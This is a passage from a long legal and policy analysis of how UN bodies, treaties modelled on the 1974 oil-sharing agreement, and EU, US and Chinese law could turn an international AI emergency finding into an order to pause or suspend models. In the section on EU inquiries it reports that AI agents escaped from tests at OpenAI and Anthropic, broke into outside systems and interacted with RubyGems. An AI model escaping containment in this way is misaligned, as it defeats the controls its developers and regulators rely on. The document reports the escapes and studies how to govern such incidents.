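China sounded more favourable but did not specifically commit to accepting binding limits. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and against forcing countries to take sides, and he promoted open-source models. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that China wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China could support such a framework and still oppose a particular order. A pause that covered open-weight developers would also restrict the models China is promoting.

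Britain and France were the most supportive. Britain's Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with atomic energy and said that the international community must regulate it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France also argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it spreads knowledge with harmful uses in biology, chemistry and hacking.

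In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, 尚 and 谭 (2026) quote the deputy representative of Russia, the fifth permanent member, as saying that humans must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on its own controls. He also wanted any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. That position is hard to reconcile with a Council order.

Some elected members were keener, including Liberia, whose ambassador argued that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". Elected members can supply most of the nine votes a resolution needs, but they can't overcome a veto.

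### What the veto makes likely

None of the permanent members has announced how it would vote on an AI emergency. The estimates below rest on what their governments have said so far, and assume that no catastrophe has changed their positions.

| Permanent member | Vote on a binding 30-day pause | Vote on a recommended pause |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Veto | Probably veto, perhaps abstain on mild wording |
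| Russia | Veto or abstain | Abstain |
| China | Uncertain; a yes is hard to imagine unless American companies also stop | Yes or abstain |
| United Kingdom | Probably yes, but reluctant to oppose the United States | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes |

The United States could vote in the Security Council even if the measure mainly concerned American companies. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on certain decisions about peaceful settlement, not on Chapter VII decisions.

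A binding pause therefore looks very unlikely in the near future. The Council would more probably hold an urgent meeting and then perhaps issue a statement. Even a formal statement by the Council's president needs the agreement of all fifteen members. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the Council was due in September 2026 to adopt its first such statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks partly about wording on new technology.

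Members sometimes avoid this difficulty by issuing statements in smaller groups, but these are not binding. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the four countries took no position on AI governance, which reflects disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in it.

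A major disaster could change the estimates. Before September 2001, few governments expected the Security Council to require every country to change its laws on terrorist finance, but it did so within three weeks of the attacks. The United States pressed for that resolution because it had been attacked and wanted other countries to act. It might press for an AI resolution for the same reason if the danger came from a foreign model or a criminal group. American proposals for a binding AI measure are likely to start with something American companies already do.

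A binding decision is therefore most likely if it is narrow. Both the United States and China have reasons to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, and they could extend resolution 1540 to do so. Borenstein and Peltz report that the two governments have also discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. If that arrangement works, it might later give the Council a trigger that both governments trust.

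A private agreement between the two countries would matter more than speeches in the Council. If they agreed to pause training together, a resolution could extend the pause to every other country in a day. Without such an agreement, a resolution would not help much, however it was worded.

### What other UN bodies may lawfully do

The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, can discuss almost any subject and recommend measures. It generally may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation the Security Council is already dealing with unless the Council asks it to, although this rule has loosened in practice. Its decisions bind members on internal matters such as the UN budget. It could therefore create and fund a body to monitor AI emergencies, but that body's inspectors could enter a data centre only with the host country's consent.

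The Assembly can still act after a veto. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure, nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours. Since 2022 the Assembly has also held a debate after each veto, normally within ten working days, at which the country that cast it may explain why. These procedures can quickly produce a recommended pause and embarrass a government that blocked a binding one, but they can't compel that government to pause. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

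According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements at the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Such wide interest would help to pass a recommendation, but it is weak evidence that the two countries with the leading developers would follow it.

The Secretary-General can act faster but has less authority. Under Article 99 of the Charter, he may bring to the Council's attention any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. Guterres used this power over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire.

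Guterres also proposed "emergency platforms", first in 2021 and in more detail in 2023. A platform would temporarily bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and others after a severe global shock. His examples included large-scale disruption in cyberspace, so an AI emergency could well qualify. The proposal would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene a platform, but not to give participants orders. Governments were cautious even about this. In the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024, they asked him to consider ways to strengthen the response to global shocks within existing authorities.

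A platform could still be useful on the first day of an emergency by bringing the developer, the affected governments and the cloud providers into one meeting, which nobody currently has a clear duty to arrange. Its lack of legal power would matter later, if someone refused to stop.

The UN's scientific panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess existing research and told it to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The panel may publish a brief on an emergency, as it did after the Hugging Face hack, and its findings could help the Council decide whether a threat exists. The panel has no right to demand a company's records, and an explicit call for a pause would probably exceed its mandate.

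National AI institutes have formed a network, but no treaty lets it issue orders. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They can test models together and agree on methods, and each institute can use whatever powers its national law gives it.

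Its members would probably understand a dangerous model better than anyone at the UN. The most sensible arrangement would be for them to supply the technical assessment and a UN body to make the recommendation, with Chinese experts involved from the start so that China had less reason to dismiss the result.

### What a recommendation still does in law

States may lawfully decline to follow a recommendation, but it can still have legal effects. Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge on the International Court of Justice, gave the classic account in a 1955 separate opinion on the General Assembly's supervision of South West Africa (now Namibia). He wrote that a state administering such a territory need not accept the Assembly's recommendation but must consider it in good faith and explain why if it decides not to follow it. He added that a state that persistently ignored the Assembly's judgment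 could eventually be acting illegally.

The duty is modest, and it was strongest in the setting Lauterpacht was discussing, where a government ran a territory under international supervision. No government has accepted comparable supervision of its AI companies. The general principle that UN members must treat the organisation's recommendations with respect has wider support, though a court would be unlikely to condemn a government that gave a serious reason for not following one.

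If a training pause were recommended, a government acting in good faith would study the evidence, consider whether it could stop the runs, and answer publicly. It could reply that the danger did not affect the models trained on its territory, or that it had chosen a different safeguard. Calling the subject a hoax without looking at the evidence would be much harder to reconcile with the duty of good faith. Even a brief written answer would help other governments by letting them check its reasons.

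A recommendation also supports states that follow it. Suppose a government suspends a foreign company's AI service after the General Assembly has recommended that step. The company's home country may complain that the measure is arbitrary or a disguised way of protecting local rivals. The government can reply that most of the world found the danger serious and recommended the same response. The recommendation doesn't automatically excuse a breach of a treaty, because the priority Article 103 gives to Charter obligations doesn't normally extend to recommendations. But many legal rules depend on whether a government acted reasonably, and the recommendation would be good evidence that it did.

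Even if a declaration contained only advice, its finding of an emergency could have a legal effect. States have a long-standing duty not to knowingly allow people to use their territory to harm other states' rights. Security Council Report notes that governments have accepted a version of this principle for cyber operations. A negligent government can argue that it did not know about the harm. That defence would no longer be plausible after a public international finding that a named model running in its country was breaking into foreign systems. The government would then have to take reasonable steps to stop the harm.

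Over time, repeated recommendations can help form customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council's debates on AI are already contributing to this, for instance by repeating the idea of meaningful human control. The process usually takes years, and a state that objects consistently from the start can often avoid being bound. The United States has objected to international control of AI since at least 2025, so custom is unlikely to oblige it to pause a training run in the next emergency.

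## Could a new treaty give a declaration binding force?

A new treaty could give a declaration binding force, because states can agree in advance to be bound by a later finding. Several existing treaties work this way. An AI treaty could oblige its members to stop large training runs for 30 days whenever an international agency found that a model met an agreed test of danger. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States would be the most important member, and it might not join even a well-designed AI treaty, since it has recently refused much weaker commitments on health.

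### Four ways to consent in advance

A government that joins such a treaty consents before it knows what the emergency will be, so it will usually want either a short list of permitted measures or a way out. Existing treaties address this concern in four main ways.

| Design and example | What makes a measure binding | Way out | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with an opt-out: WHO Constitution, Articles 21 and 22 | A majority vote of the World Health Assembly, then due notice | Reject the rules, or enter reservations, within a set period | Regulations on only two subjects, disease control and the classification of diseases |
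| Adjustments: Montreal Protocol, Article 2(9) | Consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries | Leave the whole treaty | Several rounds of tighter limits since 1990, all by consensus |
| A numerical trigger: Agreement on an International Energy Program, Articles 13 to 19 | A finding by the agency's staff, unless a special majority objects | Leave the whole treaty | Apparently never activated |
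| Orders from an agency: UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Article 162 | Consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote of the agency's council that no bloc of members opposes | Leave the whole treaty | Untested |

An ordinary treaty binds a state only after the state ratifies it, which can take years, whereas WHO regulations bind every member that does not object by a deadline. This opt-out approach is a good way to get many countries to accept routine duties, such as reporting AI incidents. It is too slow for writing rules during an emergency, since governments had ten months to reject the 2024 amendments to the health regulations. It also lets a country opt out of the rule it most dislikes, even if that country's participation matters most.

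The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The new limits bind even countries that voted against them, normally six months after formal notice. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 they decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries moved their deadline to 1996. An AI treaty could use the same method to lower a compute threshold as training became more efficient. But adding a new group of chemicals to the Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

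The law of the sea contains the closest precedent for an order to pause AI training. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining under the high seas, and its 36-member council can order a mining company to suspend work to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The MIRI draft would give its agency a similar power over training runs. The Authority has so far approved only exploration, so nobody knows how well its emergency orders would work. The United States never joined the Convention, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up American permits for mining in the same waters. A company that relied only on an American permit would be outside the Authority's control.

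### The oil treaty of 1974

The Agreement on an International Energy Program is the best example of an emergency power tied to a number. Sixteen oil-consuming countries, including the United States, Japan and West Germany, signed it just over a year after Arab producers cut off supplies in October 1973. They set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris to run it. Each member must keep a plan ready for cutting consumption. Each must also hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*.

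In the version that members amended in 2022, published in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the emergency procedure has four steps:

1. **Finding.** The agency's staff, called the Secretariat, find that the members as a group have lost, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7% of their normal consumption.
2. **Review.** A committee of senior officials meets within 48 hours to check the data, and reports within another 48.
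3. **Chance to object.** The Governing Board, in which every member government sits, meets within 48 hours of that report and then has 48 hours to decide. The measures go ahead unless a special majority votes to stop, limit or delay them.
4. **Action.** Within 15 days, each government cuts its country's consumption by 7%, and the members share the available oil.

The decision therefore comes within eight days of the finding, and the measures start within 15 days of the decision. If the loss reaches 12%, each country must cut its consumption by 10%.

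If the members normally use 40 million barrels a day and lose 4 million, or 10%, they cut consumption by 7%, which saves 2.8 million. The other 1.2 million come from their reserves, in proportion to the stocks each country has to hold. If a single country's consumption would fall by 20%, it bears the first 7 points itself and the other members supply the rest of the shortfall.

Under the voting rule, a government that dislikes a measure has to build a majority against it, whereas in most organisations it only has to prevent a majority in favour. The 2022 text lists 30 voting countries, each with three basic votes plus extra votes for its oil consumption. To stop the measures, opponents need 60% of all votes and 68 of the 90 basic votes, which means at least 23 countries. To refuse help to a single country, they need at least 27 countries. The United States has by far the most votes, 45 of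 the combined 190, but it cannot stop the measures alone.

Governments accepted this because the treaty spells out what they will have to do. Under Article 61, the Board can apply existing duties by majority, but it needs unanimity to create new ones. An AI treaty would probably need the same division. Members might let a majority trigger a 30-day pause whose terms were already in the treaty, but few would let it create a new measure during an emergency.

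### Six oil releases without the trigger

The members appear never to have activated the formal sharing system. Instead, they have jointly released oil from their reserves six times under a looser procedure, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022 and in 2026. As the IEA (2011) describes it, the staff assess the market and the Executive Director then consults the Governing Board. No numerical threshold has to be met, and governments agree on the size of the release.

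Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 was an obvious occasion to use the formal system. The world lost up to 4.3 million barrels of oil a day, but the Board decided that "no physical shortage of oil existed", as Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1990) reported. Members released oil only in January 1991, when the fighting to free Kuwait began and they activated a plan to supply 2.5 million barrels a day. GAO's *International Energy Agency*, a 1992 review by the US Congress's auditors, questioned whether an earlier release would have reduced the economic damage from high prices.

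One reason for the disuse is that the trigger measures lost supply, while the harm shows up in the price, which the treaty doesn't count. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* explains that a buyer who loses one supplier bids for oil from others. The price rises everywhere, people use less, and the shortage spreads so thinly that no country may ever lose 7% of its supply. The data were also weak, and an early audit, GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System*, warned that unreliable figures could delay activation.

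In the latest case, all 32 members agreed on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks after the US-Israeli war with Iran began, to release 400 million barrels, the largest release in the agency's history (Hernandez and Lawler, 2026, *IEA members agree to record strategic oil reserve release to tame prices*). Their contributions eventually came to 426 million barrels, about 40% of them from the United States. The IEA called the disruption the largest in the history of the oil market. If governments preferred the looser procedure even then, they may never use the trigger.

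The treaty still helped, because it had for decades required members to hold the oil stocks that let them release so much so quickly. In an AI treaty, too, the most valuable duties may be those that apply before any emergency, such as keeping a tested way to stop a training run and giving inspectors access to data centres. These duties could let governments act together quickly even if they never used the formal power.

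Every oil importer gained from the release, so the unanimous decision is unsurprising. A looser procedure that depends on agreement would work much less well for a training pause, because the main burden would fall on the United States and China, the members whose agreement it would need most.

### What would be the AI equivalent of 7%?

Nobody has proposed a convincing AI equivalent of the oil trigger. Two of its properties would be hard to copy: a barrel is roughly the same measure in every country, and the size of the shortage indicates how large the remedy should be.

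Training compute is the easiest number to measure. But it's better for deciding which models inspectors should examine than for declaring an emergency, because leading developers routinely pass the proposed limits. There is also no agreement on where to set the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

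A trigger based on damage would be easier to explain to the public. A treaty might apply when an AI system had disrupted hospitals or power supplies in three countries for more than a day. But like the reporting rules that apply only after harm, it would take effect too late for the dangers that most need a pause.

The remaining option is to base the trigger on tests of what a model can do. Suppose the treaty applied when a model, working alone, broke into a standard test network in at least 7 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% would still reach that score by luck in about 17% of tests. If two institutes each ran ten attempts and both had to see at least seven successes, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 3%. But the two tests together would miss a more dangerous model, one that succeeds 80% of the time, in 23% of cases, compared with 12% for a single test.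 More attempts would reduce both errors. With 100 attempts and the same 70% threshold, the weaker model would almost never trigger the treaty.

Statistics can't determine what the score means. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer hard biology questions and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could do the necessary work with a model's help. Such a trial would take time, so the institutes would have to run it before release.

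A treaty could copy the oil agreement's two levels. A moderate score or a serious incident would oblige the developer's government to admit inspectors and report to the other members within days. A higher score, confirmed by two institutes, would trigger a 30-day pause. The treaty would also need a way to act on dangers that no test covers. The oil agreement's triggers are based on volumes and missed damage that appeared in prices, but the agreement also allows any other emergency measure by unanimous vote.

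### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work for the Existential Risk Observatory, propose a treaty that would allow advanced AI development unless inspectors found it too dangerous. National AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold. Public evaluators with access to a model's inner workings would test models above the threshold at intervals during development. Developers might also have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that risks stay below a set level.

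If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike some rival proposals, it wouldn't exempt an international research laboratory. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers were and report how much compute they used. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty could be effective only if the United States and China joined.

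Of the AI proposals, this one comes closest to a binding declaration, because a technical finding would lead directly to a legal duty. Its main weakness is that it doesn't settle who makes the finding when institutes disagree, as they might if the American institute called a model safe and the British one called it dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. In practice, American and Chinese agencies would each judge their own country's companies.

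The oil treaty suggests that a pause could take effect after a finding unless enough votes oppose it. Suppose an AI treaty has 20 members with three basic votes each, and another 100 votes are divided by how much computing power each hosts. A country with 70% of the computing power would have 73 of the 160 votes. If a pause needed 60% of the votes, or 96, that country could block it because the others would have only 87. If a pause took effect unless 96 votes opposed it, the same country would have to persuade several others to vote against it. The institute making the finding should also be from a different country than the company under review.

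Such a rule would be fair to countries that host little compute, which is also why the United States would be reluctant to sign it. Compute votes would at least give the United States more influence than one vote per country would.

### Drafting the treaty before the crisis

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from the heads of AI companies call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. But treaties can be slow to negotiate. Baker (2024) notes in *International law and advanced AI* that governments took more than ten years to get from the first UN discussions on supervising nuclear material to an agreed statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

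The oil importers were much faster because they had just had a crisis, wanted the same thing and kept the subject narrow. They also began applying their agreement provisionally in November 1974, as far as their existing laws allowed, without waiting for ratification. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) favours narrow agreements on separate problems over a broad AI treaty, partly because they give governments less to bargain over. A treaty that dealt only with emergency pauses would fit that advice.

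Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House go further and want governments to draft such treaties now and keep them ready for a crisis. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a group of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol. A US-led draft of the amendment existed years before agreement was politically possible. They recommend fixing the core duties in advance, putting other parts in modules that negotiators can adapt to the crisis, and using existing bodies for enforcement where possible. Pre-agreed "red lines" would determine when a protocol applied.

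They base this on three earlier crises:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** Every major economy suffered at once, experts understood how the losses spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments strengthened international oversight and agreed on tougher capital rules for banks, known as Basel III.
- **The WannaCry attack of 2017.** Malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped its spread by buying a web domain. Britain improved its own response system, but little changed internationally because no institution had responsibility for the problem.
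- **COVID-19.** Governments argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. WHO lacked enforcement powers, and the pandemic agreement that followed left important commitments missing or non-binding.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce good rules when it hurts all the major powers, its cause is clear, and capable institutions already exist. This is plausible, though three cases can't prove it. It is rather discouraging for AI, because an AI emergency could easily look more like COVID-19, with a disputed cause, one country to blame, and damage that falls mostly on others.

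The success in banking is also weaker evidence for a treaty than it appears, because Basel III isn't legally binding. Countries put it into their own laws because their banks trade with one another and regulators wanted common standards. This suggests that a shared standard backed by strong commercial pressure can sometimes work better than a formal duty.

A treaty drafted in advance would save weeks of arguing over definitions and procedure. But Wilkinson and colleagues would let negotiators postpone the hardest questions, including enforcement, the sharing of costs and limits on sovereignty, until states approve the text. Those questions make up most of what a treaty for a binding pause must settle. A short agreement that settles them, even with few members, would be better than a long draft that leaves them open.

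### States that refuse or leave

The United States may refuse even a modest change to international rules. On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, it rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations, even though WHO's emergency recommendations remained advice under them. American officials argued that the changes expanded WHO's role and threatened American control over health policy. WHO replied that the amendments gave it no power to impose measures on countries. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

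Even a government that had accepted those amendments might have rejected a binding pause on its leading companies, so one that refused them looks very unlikely to accept a pause without a major change in politics. A formal US treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. China could be an obstacle too. Wilkinson and colleagues think it can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

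Drafters can block some of the ways states avoid treaty obligations. The Montreal Protocol bans reservations, by which a state joins a treaty but exempts itself from part of it. An AI treaty should ban reservations to its emergency powers, because a member that exempted its own companies from a pause would benefit from the pause without sharing the burden.

Withdrawal is less of a threat to a short pause than to a permanent ban. A member of the oil treaty must give 12 months' notice before it leaves. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a country that gave notice on the first day of a 30-day pause would remain bound until long after the pause ended. It could still break the rule. A government that plans ahead could also wait out the year, so members would need to watch a departing state closely.

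A stricter rule could keep the treaty from taking effect until certain countries had joined. This would reassure companies that their main rivals were bound too, but the treaty might never take effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries. It is still not in force after 30 years, and the United States and China are among those that haven't ratified it. An AI treaty could instead apply a pause only to members and delay the largest commitments until both the United States and China joined, which would at least allow inspections and reporting to begin.

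### A pact among the countries with the chips

A pact among the few countries that host most of the advanced compute could be enough for a training pause if both the United States and China joined. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the United States hosts most AI supercomputers, with China second. Adding the main European, Asian and Gulf hosts would leave few places for a large training run. A pact without the United States would leave out most of the compute. If only China stayed out, the pact could still slow American companies and their partners, but they would worry from the start about losing their lead.

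The oil agreement shows that a small group of countries can act before everyone has joined. France did not join until 1992, and the other members acted without it. Baker cites a more ambitious precedent, the 1990 agreement on chemical weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union. In it, the two countries promised to work towards a global ban, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which any state can join, followed in 1993.

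Countries outside an AI pact would have reasonable objections. A dangerous model could harm them even though they had no say in when to stop it. If members suspended a model already in use, hospitals elsewhere could lose a service because of a vote their governments had no part in. Excluded countries might also suspect that members wanted to keep them from catching up. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that poorer countries had little influence over the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, though the crisis had hurt them too.

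A treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't accepted them, but its members can encourage outsiders to join because they control the chips and companies that outsiders depend on. The Montreal Protocol bars its parties from trading controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and every UN member has now joined. Baker suggests that an AI agreement could deny chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

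He also recommends opening the pact to all states and giving those that join access to the most advanced systems. This copies the bargain in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb. Access would probably attract more countries than threats would, and it would counter the charge that the pact exists to protect its members' lead. Members of the oil treaty also make a useful promise not to seek a larger share of the world's oil during an emergency. Members of an AI pact could likewise promise not to take customers or chips from outsiders during a pause.

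Companies could still move their training to a country outside the pact, so the pact would have to cover training that members' companies do abroad, including on rented chips.

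## How would a declaration become an order to an AI company?

A declaration would become an order to a company only if a government, or the European Union, used its own law to issue that order. The EU has the clearest power to suspend a model that the public can use. The United States can cut off foreign users within hours, but Congress has passed no law for suspending a model at home. China could probably act quickly under its general rules for online services. In all three places, the written rules are poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally.

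### Why the duty stops at the state

A binding decision of the UN Security Council normally obliges states, not companies, so each government needs authority under its own law to carry it out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice without legislation, although the judgment bound the United States under international law. In 1976, a US appeals court had taken much the same view of a Security Council resolution on Namibia.

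Some countries have passed laws to fill this gap. The UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the US president carry out measures that the Council has decided on under Article 41, mainly by restricting trade and communications with foreign countries and their nationals. Britain's United Nations Act 1946 lets ministers make orders for the same purpose. Both laws depend on a Council decision, so a recommendation from the General Assembly or a new AI body would not activate either.

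A company can also accept an international body's authority by contract, as seabed mining companies do with the International Seabed Authority. An AI developer could similarly agree to suspend a model on request. This would avoid most of the problems below, but only for companies willing to sign.

### One recommendation in three jurisdictions

Suppose an international body finds that criminals are using a closed model to break into hospital networks, and recommends that every state suspend public access to the model for 14 days. An American company makes the model and sells it in the United States and the EU. For the Chinese case, assume instead that a Chinese company owns the model and runs it on the company's own servers.

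The speeds in the table are estimates for officials who already have good evidence.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order it | European Commission | Commerce Department for foreign users; a federal court for everyone | Cyberspace Administration of China or another regulator |
| Legal ground | AI Act, Article 93, or urgent interim measures | Export-control law; consumer protection law in court | Rules on generative AI services |
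| Speed | Days | Hours for foreign users, days for a court order | Hours to days |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines and prison for wilful export violations; contempt of court | Fines or closure of the service under related laws |
| Appeal | EU courts | Very limited for export controls; ordinary appeal against an injunction | Review by the agency, then a lawsuit |

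Officials in each of these places would still have to satisfy the conditions in their own law. They could use the recommendation as evidence that the danger was serious, but it would not itself be the legal ground for an order.

### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers over general-purpose models:

1. **Alert (Article 90).** The EU has its own scientific panel, separate from the UN's. It can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. At least a simple majority of the panel must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).
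2. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and answers from the developer.
3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the same access as the developer's employees, including access to the weights. It can also make the developer turn off logs that would record the testers' work.
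4. **Restriction (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. An international declaration would not count as an alert under Article 90, but it could prompt the panel to send one. The Commission can use Article 93 without waiting for an alert.

Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" these measures (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*), but Article 101 lets it fine a developer that ignores the request. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

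The Commission could restrict a model on the first day. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it restricts or withdraws a model. The main source of delay is the developer's right to be heard. The AI Act borrows some procedural rights from EU product-safety law (Springlex, 2024), which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond. That is as long as the whole two-week suspension. Authorities can skip this step when the danger is urgent, but they must hear the company soon afterwards.

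The implementing regulation adds a faster route, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It must also find that the developer appears to have broken the AI Act. In the hospital example, the Commission could argue that the developer had failed in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

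This interim power has two weaknesses. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure among the acts for which the Commission can fine a developer. A developer could also argue that the Commission has given itself a power the AI Act doesn't grant, because interim measures appear only in a regulation about procedure. The Commission would therefore be wise to send an Article 93 request alongside any interim measure.

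The Commission could not fine a developer during the 14 days, because the developer has at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. A developer might therefore be tempted to ignore the order and pay later. For a company with a yearly turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, two weeks of EU sales would bring in about €380 million, while the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. Ignoring the order would lose the company money if the fine were near the maximum, but the fine has to be proportionate, and for a two-week breach it might be much smaller.

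The developer could challenge the order before the EU's General Court. The order would stay in force during the case unless the developer asked the court's president to put it on hold and the president agreed. An ordinary judgment would come long after a 14-day suspension had ended, so in practice the president's ruling on that urgent request would decide the matter.

Some practical problems remain. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff in July. For models already on the market before August 2025, PPC Land reports that the full powers start only in August 2027, though few of those models are still near the frontier. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a developer can say it has shut down one model and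 switched to another. An order that names a single model should therefore also cover renamed and lightly modified versions of it.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has not yet used its power to restrict a model after AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. As of 6 December 2026, it had only asked the two companies for information and was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It wants to know more about the break-ins and whether they affected organisations in the EU. Formal proceedings, which could lead to fines, might open in December or January.

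*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Soares adds that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report, required by the AI Act, on an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software for programmers.

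The Commission does not need to open formal proceedings to demand information, test a model or ask a developer to withdraw it, so such proceedings matter less in an emergency than they might seem to.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," the lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He doubts that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

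An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules in the testing phase. But the rules apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission has also told Soares, more broadly, that developers' duties to manage systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

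Both sides have some support in the text. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this gives the Commission only weak support. The AI Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which is a poor description of an accidental escape. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the law regulates products, so its central ideas concern putting things on the market. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, offers the Commission a better argument. It says a case can be made that the AI Act starts to apply once a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it.

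The dispute wouldn't affect the 14-day example, because that model is already on the market. It would matter a great deal if a declaration asked governments to stop a company from running an unreleased model. The Commission could try to stop it, but the company would have a serious defence, and the outcome would be uncertain until a court ruled.

### What American law can reach

No US agency has a general power to halt an AI model. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reports that Congress has not created such a power and that state AI laws instead require reports, assessments or disclosure. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI doesn't specify who may halt a model, and it states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement for new models. In July members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which will have no legal force unless it is enacted.

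The government would therefore have to rely on older laws written for other purposes. The main candidates differ in whether they reach Americans.

| Law | What it lets the government do | Use by Americans | Training run in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Restrict transfers of goods, software and technology to foreigners | Not directly | Only the part that foreign staff or partners play |
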